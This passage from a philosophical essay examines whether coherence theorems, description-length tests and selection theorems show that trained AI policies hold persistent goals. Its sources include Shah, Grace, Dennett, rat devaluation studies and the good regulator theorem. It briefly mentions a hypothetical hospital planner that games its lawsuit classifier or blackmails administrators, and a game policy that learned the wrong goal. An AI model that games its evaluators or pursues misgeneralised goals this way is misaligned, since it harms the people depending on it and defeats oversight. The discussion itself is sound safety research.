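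A robot that always uses the can maximizes a utility of 1 for the can and 0 for the other places. A third robot moves trash from the floor to the can and otherwise leaves it alone. Its choices between the can and the shelf are inconsistent, so the two must have equal utility, but it still maximizes a utility that ranks both above the floor.

The same reasoning applies to longer tasks, working backward from the end. An earlier state has the same value as the best final state the system can still reach from it. If the robot sometimes carries trash to the kitchen and sometimes to the hall when it could have done either, the kitchen and the hall must be equally good. If trash in the kitchen ends up in the can and trash in the hall ends up on the floor, the can and the floor must be equally good too.

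As-if maximization now excludes something, though not much. There are 27 possible policies for the robot's last move, and the theorem excludes only the six that send trash from the three starting places to three different destinations. With ten places, it would exclude about one policy in 2,750. A policy picked at random would on average leave about a third of the ten places unused, so it would count as maximizing a utility function that only ranks those places below the rest. It therefore matters how demanding the utility function is, as well as whether one exists.

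The result depends entirely on the restriction to final states. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if we may also attach rewards to earlier steps, every policy is again optimal for some reward function. They think people who call coherence trivial have misunderstood the question, which is whether a system maximizes utility over some specific kind of thing. Their version also needs no traders or money pumps, and they expect it to extend to policies that are only nearly optimal. It is harder to extend to systems that are unsure what state they are in, as most real systems are. The proof assigns a value to each earlier state, and this stops making sense once the system can't tell those states apart.

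Resources can play the same role as final states. If utility depends only on which city the traveller ends up in and how much money it has left, the round trip is a loss of $150. But then one has to show that the system's utility depends on money and cities and not on trips. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post granted that a utility maximizer from the restricted class may well be alarming, but asked for the argument that a superintelligent AI would come from that class.

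Ngo adds that the restriction excludes goals that people actually have. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. The final state of the world wouldn't settle whether she succeeded, because records may be missing or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole piece won't be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely believing that he played the rest. The traveller's choices also form a cycle only if we ignore differences that people find unimportant. It comes back to San Francisco older and perhaps sunburnt, which can count as a different outcome, just as a plum at noon can count as a different good from a plum at one o'clock. Ngo later lost confidence in his exact definitions of coherence over time, but not in the overall argument.

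For trained policies, training supplies part of the missing premise because it works against behaviour that lowers the final reward, such as the coding agent's endless switching between tabs and spaces. This is a good reason to expect something close to as-if maximization over final results, at least on tasks like those in training. People who accept the optimistic inference agree that trained policies score well on such tasks, but they deny that the policies keep pursuing those results on other tasks.

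### What the system would have done

A single history is little evidence for the description, but requiring it to fit everything the system would do in other circumstances isn't enough by itself to give it more content, because Shah's recipe already uses the whole policy. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves a more general version. It imagines an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer explains these responses by attributing to the system beliefs about its environment and the goal of making some success event happen at least once. Some explanation of this kind always fits. If the system is deterministic, its actual policy is even the only optimal one under some such explanation, in which it "believes" that it will lose every chance of success the moment it does anything else.

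McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognize agents by their behaviour alone. They doubt anyone would find such an explanation useful, and their framework doesn't yet rank explanations from better to worse.

The no-go theorem depends on the observer's freedom to choose the system's beliefs along with its goal. Once we fix a candidate goal and the real environment, we can learn something from how the system would behave if its actions led to different results. *Discovering agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A summary of the work gives the example of a rock stuck in a pipe. The rock may happen to be exactly the right size to reduce the flow of water, but it would stay the same size in a wider pipe, so it doesn't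 meet the definition.

It makes a big difference whether a reward-shaped policy is still being trained when its situation changes. Suppose engineers swap the cleaning robot's left and right motors. If they then continue training, the robot will probably learn to reach the can again, but this shows only that training adapts the policy. If they freeze the weights before the swap and the robot still reaches the can after some fumbling, the policy itself adapts. This result would count directly against the optimistic inference, which predicts that the robot will stop pursuing the can when the situation changes enough.

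### Whether a goal gives the shorter description

Another approach is to allow any utility function and check whether it makes the system's behaviour simpler to predict. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximizer. One program that predicts the twitching robot just prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the results of every possible movement and picks the one that best satisfies the utility function from Shah's recipe, but it is far longer and predicts nothing extra. A chess program, by contrast, is much easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

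Fernandez also offers a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to a person if that person can predict it best by treating it as a maximizer. Shah replied that many people's best model of their laptop is that it pursues some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to the looser version, but it has less force against the version about program length, which doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about computers.

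Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a similar idea into a calculation. A triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" explanation assigns each action a fixed probability that depends only on what is in front of the triangle and which way it last moved. In an "agent" explanation, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. The calculation starts with even odds between the two kinds of explanation and compares how well each predicts the observed path.

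When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds in favour of a device rose to over 200 million to one. When it followed the walls, the odds also strongly favoured a device, although an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid walls. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, an agent became over 900 times as likely as a device. A clumsy route to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps when 36 would have done, favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one, because a simple reaction rule was so unlikely to get there. In one run the triangle changed its destination halfway, and the calculation favoured an agent only if it allowed goals to change. So a system can score high for agency on this test without sticking to one aim.

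Orseau and colleagues discuss the most relevant example for trained policies, though they do no calculation for it. AlphaGo contained a neural network that could play Go well just by responding to the position on the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a huge list of weights, whereas the description "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. So the best description of a system that only responds to situations can be an outcome that its responses tend to bring about.

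If we compare descriptions by program length, the description of a system as a maximizer can be shorter than the mechanical one by at most a fixed amount, however complicated the behaviour is. This is because we can turn any maximizer description into a mechanical one by adding a program that computes what a maximizer would do, and that program has a fixed length. Counting computing time as well can avoid the problem, since working out what a maximizer would do may take very long, but the result then depends on how we weigh length against time.

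Simplicity may also pick out the wrong goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows a person's whole policy and tries to split it into a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns rewards into actions. In one split, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is essentially Shah's recipe, and it is among the simplest splits that fit the policy. Another simple split reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner seek the lowest one.

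The degenerate splits are simple because they add only a few lines to the shortest description of the policy. Fernandez's test is stricter, since a description in terms of a goal has to do better than the mechanical description. But the result still means that the observer must fix the planner in advance, for instance by assuming that the system is fairly competent. Otherwise a chess program that plays to win can be described just as simply as one that tries to lose and is extremely bad at losing.

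### How much a goal helps to predict

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it is pursuing a particular goal. Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right, each equally likely. The mouse can smell where the cheese is and has to pick a direction. For a single decision among $n$ possible actions, their score is

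$$\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big]-\log\frac{1}{n},\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}.$$

$\pi_\beta$ is an imaginary mouse that pursues utility $U$ with competence $\beta$, where a $\beta$ of zero means choosing at random. The formula finds the competence that best predicts the real mouse and compares that prediction with random guessing. If the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50 and random guessing has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour depends just as strongly on where the cheese is.

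The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four and scored an optimal policy each time. The score for the official goal fell as the target grew, since more policies reached it by luck. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy's behavior, the score stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal described it better.

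Shah's problem returns if the utility is allowed to depend on the system's own actions. Every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, which is why MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. The measure becomes informative only when someone names a variable outside the system that the system might be trying to influence, such as the location of the cheese. The twitching robot scores zero for the location of the trash if its twitches can't move the trash.

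Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese gets the same score as one wandering about. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, its movements don't show whether it wanted to end up there. They also ask what the goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later, or only to stop being hungry, and each of these goals corresponds to a different utility function.

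The first two cases seem fairly harmless. They show that some environments give no evidence either way, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't prove the absence of a goal. Identifying the goal is a more serious problem, because goals that fit equally well in one maze can lead to different behaviour in another. The score describes behaviour only in the environment used to measure it. A mouse that always goes towards the smell of cheese gets the same score as one that always goes towards cheese, unless the smell and the cheese are in different places.

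### Grace and Ngo on pressure towards goals

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks Shah's objection doesn't rule out a weaker argument about what is likely, because coherence can make some behaviour more probable without making any behaviour impossible. Inventing a utility function that fits a system's behaviour also doesn't show that the system is coherent, since coherence depends on the preferences the system actually has.

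Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for no more than the $5 plan offered. If the assistant is driven by wanting better memberships and wanting to save money, but weighs the two differently from one decision to the next, it is losing money that it wants to keep. The assistant or its makers then have a reason to change it. The assistant may instead want this exact series of purchases, in which case that reason doesn't apply.

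Grace expects such changes to make existing preferences more consistent. An agent that will trade ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It will also waste less, and so push the world more steadily in one direction. Almost no such process would produce a robot that values one particular series of twitches.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions for a system to correct its inconsistent preferences: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely losses must be large enough to matter, the prospect of loss must motivate it, and it must be able to change its own preferences. The pressure toward coherence may be too weak to matter in many cases, and humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. The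 pressure doesn't apply at all to something without preferences.

Ngo replied that a better argument about probabilities wouldn't fill the main gap. He thinks we still need an account of what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximizer, because the purely behavioural account applies to everything. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but in a footnote she suggests that one might be a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a fact about behaviour. Ngo compares utility to the health points of characters in computer games. Theorems about health points might be correct, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible wouldn't make much progress.

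Ngo is right that Grace needs to give a definition, but her footnote does exclude some systems. The twitching robot, for example, doesn't tend to bring about any outcome across a range of circumstances, provided that the robot's own movements don't count as an outcome.

The larger difficulty is that the argument starts from a system that already has goals. In the discussion that followed, Shah and Grace largely agreed that coherence pressure could turn something with weak or conflicting goals into something with strong ones. Shah doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals. Someone who accepts the optimistic inference thinks that ordinary training doesn't lead to persistent aims in the first place, so they can accept Grace's argument and say that it applies to other systems.

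### What the optimistic inference has to deny

The optimistic inference makes a prediction about situations that differ from those in training. Describing a policy as a maximizer contradicts that inference only if the description also implies a prediction about such situations. Shah's recipe doesn't imply one, since it assigns a point to whatever happens next. The explanations that McGregor and colleagues construct don't either. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does if we already know that the policy is also close to optimal in the new situations for some demanding utility over final states, but that is what is in dispute.

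Program length and predictive gain are more useful tests here because a policy can fail them. But they aren't theorems about what capable systems must be like, and somebody has to apply them to a particular policy. They can establish that a policy pursues an outcome, as the Go network shows. Most positions in a long game of Go are new to the network, and in most of them its responses still tend towards winning. A set of responses can therefore pursue an outcome through a huge number of unfamiliar situations, so being a set of responses doesn't in general imply having no persistent aim.

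But if someone changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the same network with frozen weights would keep playing for more territory and lose. Its behavior passes the short-description test, but it doesn't adapt when its actions have different results. The range of situations in which a policy pursues an outcome depends on which changes it can handle, and we can't identify those changes just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function.

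## As-if descriptions and internal representation

"It wants to win at Go" is a good short description of AlphaGo's network, but it doesn't establish whether anything inside the network represents winning. The same question can be put more exactly for the coherence theorems, since an expected-utility description consists of probabilities, utilities and a rule for combining them. Suppose such a description fits a trained policy's choices perfectly, with a simple utility function rather than one built to fit the behaviour by Shah's recipe. If the policy then had to contain something corresponding to those parts, we could use the theorems to infer an internal goal directly from behaviour.

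### The same choices from different beliefs

The philosopher Lyle Zynda gave a reason for doubt in 2000. He started with an agent that maximizes expected utility for some probability function $p$, and replaced $p$ with another measure of belief, $b = 9p + 1$. This measure runs from 1 to 10 and breaks the laws of probability. An impossible event gets 1 instead of 0, for example. Zynda then changed the decision rule to compensate, so that the value of an option is

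$$\sum_E \big[\,b(E)\,u(E) - u(E)\,\big],$$

where $u(E)$ is the utility of the option's result if event $E$ happens. Since $b - 1 = 9p$, this sum is always nine times the expected utility, and it ranks any set of options in the same order.

Suppose the cleaning robot is 90% confident that the can is on its left. Going to the correct side is worth 10, going to the wrong side is worth 0, and waiting for a human is worth 8.5 either way. On Zynda's measure, its belief in "left" is 9.1 and its belief in "right" is 1.9.

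| Option | $p$ with the ordinary rule | $b$ with the ordinary rule | $b$ with Zynda's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 9 | 91 | 81 |
| Wait | 8.5 | 93.5 | 76.5 |
| Go right | 1 | 19 | 9 |

A robot that used $b$ with the ordinary rule would wait, but with Zynda's rule it goes left, just as it would using $p$ with the ordinary rule. So the "unique" probability function that a representation theorem yields is unique only if we assume the ordinary rule.

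Perhaps $p$ and $b$ are just two ways of writing the same belief. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends this view with a comparison to length. We could measure length on a scale where the length of a whole is the product of the lengths of its two parts, rather than their sum. We would have to rewrite the law that relates a spring's stretch to the force on it, but the spring would be the same. The view seems right about Zynda's example.

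But the paper also discusses a case in which the same preferences come from a different psychology, because the agent values the same result differently in different circumstances. A second robot, for example, might think left and right equally likely but care much more about what happens if the can is on the left. It values reaching the can at 18 on the left and 2 on the right, and waiting at 15.3 if the can is on the left and 1.7 if it is on the right. Averaging over the two locations gives 9 for going left, 8.5 for waiting and 1 for going right, the same as for the first robot.

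Suppose both robots then learn that someone has just moved the can to a side chosen by coin toss. The first robot lowers its confidence in "left" to 50%, so each direction is worth only 5, and it waits. The second already thought the odds were even, so it still goes left. The two descriptions fitted every earlier choice between these options equally well, but they predict different choices once the robots learn something new.

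### What a representation theorem leaves out

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems can't establish what an agent believes or wants. Representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic doesn't make it one. In another example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his dispositions to choose as they were. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, yet he still does what keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires because it uses only his choices.

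Meacham and Weisberg respond to the objection that no mind could work like that by arguing that it adds an assumption about minds that the theorem doesn't provide. They then ask whether this assumption is an empirical claim or a definition.

As an empirical claim about people, the claim fits the evidence poorly. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. Some psychological theories describe such choices better than expected utility theory does. A more cautious version is that if an agent's preferences did obey the axioms, the probabilities and utilities from the theorem would describe its actual state of mind. Meacham and Weisberg think there is no evidence for this, since nobody has met such an agent and many different mechanisms could give it those preferences. They compare it to claiming that a perfect utilitarian would have no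 bodily desires. A perfect utilitarian might have none, but might instead have ordinary desires and enough willpower to resist them.

An argument from coherence to internal goals in AI would need the cautious version, because it concerns systems more consistent than people. AI researchers have an advantage over Holmes's doctors because they can probe the inside of a trained network. But any evidence of internal goals would then come from the probing, not from the theorem.

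The alternative is to define "beliefs" and "desires" as whatever the theorem assigns. The claim that the agent has them is then true by definition, but it no longer concerns anything inside the agent. Meacham and Weisberg point out that saying the agent acts as if it had these desires only repeats that its preferences obey the axioms, which we had to assume before applying the theorem.

They leave open that agents have real degrees of belief and desire. They even object to Zynda's own conclusion, that the only real features of belief are those shared by every representation that fits the preferences. That would leave little more than a ranking of events by likelihood. Nobody needs to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but choosing whether to stake it on Bush or Dick Cheney being an alien takes some thought. How much more likely one thing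 seems than another apparently affects how people think, and a ranking doesn't include that information.

### Behaviourism and mentalism

Some economists would say that the theorems leave out nothing that matters. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defended "mindless economics" in 2008, hold that the only evidence for an economic theory is what people choose, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On this view, a utility function is a compact record of choices, and it is pointless to ask whether the chooser represents it internally.

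Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this position behaviourism. They defend mentalism, the view that beliefs and preferences are real in the way electrons are. They think behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise accept only choices as evidence and still have a theory about the beliefs and preferences behind them.

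Their positive argument has three premises. Our best theories of economic decisions include things that play the role of preferences and beliefs. In any normal science, we provisionally accept as real whatever our best theories require, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Economics is a normal science. They conclude that we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

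Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show that the dispute affects practice. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium or a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size explains both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, trying to win the host's approval, or acting on a complicated preference about apples in particular company. Each explanation fits both choices, but they may predict different behavior when the guest is alone in the kitchen.

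The argument about electrons is hard to apply to trained networks. Its first premise is plausible for people, because we have no good theory of human decisions that leaves out beliefs and preferences, but the two sides of the AI dispute disagree about whether the best theory of a given network will include goals. The example of the guest is easier to apply, since it requires only that different explanations can fit all the choices seen so far and predict different next choices.

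### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, takes a position between these two. He holds that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour we can predict, reliably and extensively, by treating it as a rational agent, a method he calls the intentional stance. On his view, whether the method works on a given system is an objective fact, though we need the method to see it.

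In one of his examples, a woman answers the phone in her kitchen. A listener who hears only her side of the call gathers that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The listener predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian that could calculate the path of every particle would reach the same prediction, but only by working through each turn and near-collision on the road. If it saw only particles, it would miss a real pattern, because the husband could have taken many other routes and still arrived with the wine.

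A lectern behaves just like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, so the method may seem to work on everything. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. Shah's recipe fails for the same reason, since it also fits the description to behaviour we already know.

Dennett's view also has more implications for a system's internals than it seems to. If we disconnect a thermostat from the boiler and attach it to a water tank, it will regulate the water level equally well, so little about its internal state concerns heat in particular. Suppose it can also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. It could then do very few other jobs without internal changes, and if we put it somewhere new, its internal state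 would change to suit the place. Dennett concludes that rich and versatile competence severely limits how a system can be built. He expects the system's organization to represent the environment, at least implicitly.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to different smells, sounds and sights, and no single chemical or physiological explanation will cover all of this behaviour and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food then brings together facts that would otherwise have nothing in common. By this standard we don't need to say that a thermostat wants anything, since one simple mechanism explains every time it closes its switch.

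In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope count Dennett as an ally in rejecting what they call goal realism. This is the idea that an AI has a "goal slot" whose contents explain the rest of its behaviour, so that changing the contents would redirect all its abilities towards a new goal. They argue that keeping goals separate from skills is inefficient, because the system has to retain information that is useless for its current goal in case it is useful for another. They expect training to favour specialized systems instead.

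Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit internal objective can be a poor guide to behaviour. In their example, a hospital planner uses a language model to propose plans and a classifier to pick the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They think that, with a huge number of proposals, the planner would be more likely to pick a plan that exploits the classifier's flaws, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, than a ruthless way of avoiding lawsuits, such as blackmailing the administrators.

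This is a good reason not to infer too much from finding an objective inside a system. But the forecast comes from considering how the classifier learned from past cases, which is a fact about the mechanism. No one could have predicted the cleaning from a record of the sensible plans the system picked when it had few proposals.

In a footnote, Belrose and Pope say that an agent's goal can't change without a change in its behaviour "in some possible scenario". They argue that a difference in goals that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences. Even if this is true, it doesn't help us predict what a trained policy will do, because training includes only a tiny fraction of the possible scenarios. Two policies might behave identically in every training scenario and still have different goals by Belrose and Pope's standard.

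### A lookup table and a planner

Two hypothetical cleaning robots are trained in a house where the trash can is in the kitchen. They can get from the living room to the kitchen through the hall, or by a longer route through the dining room and the pantry. All the doors are open during training.

One robot contains a table with three entries: from the living room, go to the hall; from the hall, go to the kitchen; in the kitchen, drop the trash in the can. The other contains a map of the house and a list that scores trash in the can as 1 and every other result as 0. It searches the map for the shortest route to the best result. In training, the robots make the same moves, and the same utility function describes both.

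If someone then locks the door between the hall and the kitchen, the first robot goes to the hall and pushes against the door until its battery runs out. The second crosses that door off its map and goes back through the dining room.

An engineer could instead leave the doors alone and change the value assigned to the can. Say the owner has bought a garden bin and now keeps toys in the old can. If the engineer changes the planner's list to 0 for the can and 1 for the bin, the planner takes the next piece of trash to the garden, although nobody has ever rewarded it for doing so. The table has no such number to change, so a robot that uses it will keep putting trash in with the toys until the engineer rewrites the entries or trains it again.

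These results depend on the details of each policy, not on whether it is called a "table" or a "planner". A larger table might have an entry for standing in the hall with the door locked. A planner would keep pushing at the door, as the small table does, if it couldn't correct its map or if it worked out a complete route in the living room and never looked again.

A table that matched the planner in every situation would be enormous. A building with 30 doors has over a billion combinations of open and locked doors, and the table would need an entry for each, whereas the planner needs only a map and a way to search it. As in Dennett's point about versatile competence, a robot that handles many combinations it never encountered in training is unlikely to be using a small table.

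If the giant table existed, it would have the same goals as the planner under Dennett's definition, but a goal realist could deny that it had any. This disagreement doesn't affect what either robot will do as long as neither is changed. It matters when engineers edit or retrain them, because changing one number redirects the planner, and the table has no equivalent number to change.

### Outcome devaluation in rats

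Psychologists have long asked a similar question about animals. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may only have a habit of pressing when it sees the lever, or it may press because it expects that particular food and wants it. In both cases the food has made pressing more likely, so watching the rat during training doesn't tell us which explanation is right.

In 1981 Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind without requiring a press. They then made some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for, and the others ill after eating the free food, so that each group came to dislike a different food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food.

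The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now brought something unpleasant, because it brought nothing. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. A plain habit of pressing would have been equally strong in both groups. Like such a habit, the robot with the small table would not adjust, and would keep using the can after it had become a toy box.

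The length of training complicates this. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more practice kept pressing even after they had come to dislike the food, as if pressing had become a habit. But other results conflict with this, including those in Rescorla and Colwill's 1985 paper, *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*.

A related series of experiments changed the rats' hunger instead of making them ill. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry, and some were later tested when they weren't hungry. After moderate training, these rats pressed less only if they had eaten the pellets again while not hungry, and so could find out that the pellets were now worth less to them. After extended training, this experience made no difference, which again looks like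 habit.

A second experiment found that the change depended more on how many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry than on how long they had practised pressing. The rats with extended training had eaten far more pellets in that state. In a last experiment, the researchers gave such rats more pellets while they weren't hungry, and the rats then pressed less. These rats seem to have still been acting on the value of the food, but with an old estimate that took a lot of new experience to change.

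So the test gives clearer evidence when an animal passes it than when it fails. A rat that stops pressing must be using the value of the food in some way, while one that keeps pressing may have a habit or an outdated value. Likewise, if the engineer had changed the wrong entry in the planner's list, the planner would have kept using the can, and an observer might have mistaken the planner for a table.

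These experiments also bear on the optimistic inference, because they are a counterexample to the idea that reward can leave behind only responses to situations. Reward shaped the rats' pressing, yet at least after moderate training they weren't simply repeating a response that reward had strengthened. But a rat starts training with an evolved brain that can already learn what leads to what, and an untrained network may have nothing comparable, so the result is weak evidence about how often training a network has the same effect.

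### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Even if we knew a policy was a planner, we would still need to know what it planned for. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gave the example of a policy that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the policy learned to go right instead of to the coin. Either goal would have explained its behaviour in training. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the policy learned to go to the coin.

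More varied training thus reduced the number of descriptions that fitted and also changed the policy. But we still don't know whether a policy that goes to the coin wherever it is would find a way round a new obstacle. To predict that, we would have to know whether it contains anything like the planner's map, or test it on levels with obstacles.

People who accept the optimistic inference face the same difficulty. When they predict that a policy will give up once its situation changes enough, they assume that it works like the robot with the small table. That reward shaped the policy doesn't establish this, because the same rewards would have reinforced every move the planner made in training. The table becomes less plausible as the range of tasks grows, and how fast depends on how much information about the world a policy needs to succeed at all of them.

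## Selection theorems and the need for a world model

Nobody knows in advance what is inside a trained network, so a proof about the information it contains has to start from how well it performs. In 2021 Wentworth proposed a research programme to look for such proofs, and he called them selection theorems. The term covers any result about what systems will be like if a process selects them for success in a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, competition between firms or neural network training.

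### From success to structure

Wentworth wants to know what form a goal or world model takes in a system produced by selection. The goal might be one utility function or several, and it might concern the state of the world, whole histories or things the system can only infer. A theorem usually assumes some of these answers and derives others. He expects most theorems to be narrow at first and hopes people can later combine them.

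He counts the coherence theorems as early examples, since a process that penalizes waste will tend to remove dominated strategies. But he thinks their assumptions fit real agents badly, partly because they leave out memory and other internal state. A selection theorem can also begin with the selection process's own measure of success, such as reward in training, rather than with an agent's preferences, as coherence arguments do. The system then doesn't need to have preferences at all. This avoids the main gap in Grace's argument, which applies only to systems that already have goals.

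The Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the size of a bet, is a simple example. Suppose many gamblers bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who stakes a fifth of their money on heads every time will grow it by about 2% per bet in the long run. Someone who stakes half will lose about 3% per bet, because a win followed by a loss leaves them with three-quarters of what they had. After enough bets, nearly all the money belongs to people who staked close to a fifth, which is what a maximizer of the expected logarithm of wealth would do. Those people may just have been following a family tradition, since the result predicts how the richest gamblers bet without assuming anything about what they want.

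To apply such a result to AI, we also need a reason to think that training finds policies close to the most successful ones. Developers can partly check this by measuring how often a policy succeeds. But the Kelly criterion concerns only behaviour. The optimistic inference depends on the claim that training produces only responses tied to situations, and to test that claim we need a theorem about what a successful policy contains.

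### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) thought they had proved that a good regulator has to model what it regulates. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and hoped to give neuroscience a foundation. If they were right, a brain that keeps its owner alive has to model its surroundings.

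Take a device that heats and cools a room. The weather is in some state $s$, the device responds with an action $r$, and together they determine the room's temperature $z$. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy:

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied.

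Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally common. The device can get the room to 20 degrees every day by heating when it is cold, doing nothing when it is mild and cooling when it is hot. Suppose it instead tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat or do nothing, and the room is at 12 degrees when it does nothing. The room will then be at 20 degrees five-sixths of the time, and the entropy of its temperature will be 0.65 bits. The device can lower the entropy by always producing whichever outcome is already more common, so it should always heat on cold days.

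The same reasoning applies to any state in which a regulator can produce different outcomes, so an optimal regulator produces a single outcome in each state. It may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex. For the remaining regulators, the action is a function of the state, $r=h(s)$, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

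The theorem counts a regulator as a model even if its action is a constant function of the system's state. Suppose a deep cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as its hatch is shut. A device that always shuts the hatch keeps the entropy of the cellar's temperature at zero and never acts at random. Its action is trivially a function of the weather, so the device counts as a model of the weather, as would a hatch that had rusted shut. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) raises this objection and treats the theorem as a neat result about random variables and entropy that tells us little about models. It also notes that low entropy isn't enough to make a regulator useful, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would achieve it.

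Wentworth (2021) adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof assumes the regulator knows the state perfectly, so it never has to infer anything. He removes this assumption and shows that, when the regulator has only partial evidence, the simplest optimal regulator acts as if it calculated the probability of each state and then forgot the evidence. But this is another as-if description, and the regulator might not calculate any probabilities.

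In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) keep the conclusion that every good regulator has a model, but they change what "model" means. They define a good regulator as a system that, from suitable starting conditions, forever keeps itself and its surroundings within a set of good states that an observer chooses. The observer can then always interpret the system's internal states as beliefs about what state the environment might be in, which the system updates as new input arrives. These beliefs may be trivial. The device in the cellar, for example, needs only one internal state, so any belief we assign to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues use this account to explain how some simple artificial creatures do their jobs with no apparent model. Like the beliefs and goals that McGregor and colleagues could assign to any system, these models are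 too easy to attribute to count against the optimistic inference.

### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth's main repair adds a delay. The regulator receives some information and has to select what to keep before it receives its task.

Suppose the cleaning robot tours the house in the morning and can carry one short note into the evening, when its owner sends it a job. If the owner only ever asks it to clean the kitchen, the note only has to record whether the kitchen is dirty. But suppose the owner might offer it any of a huge number of jobs, and the tour suggested a 30% chance of trash in the pantry. One possible job gives 100 points for trash from the pantry and deducts 35 for the trip, so the robot should turn it down. At 40%, it should accept. A robot whose notes didn't distinguish 30% from 40% would get one of these cases wrong.

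Wentworth proves that the stored information must be equivalent to the probabilities of the possible states, given the earlier evidence, if four conditions hold:

- The regulator's decisions are optimal.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to keep what it needs from the first stage until it decides.
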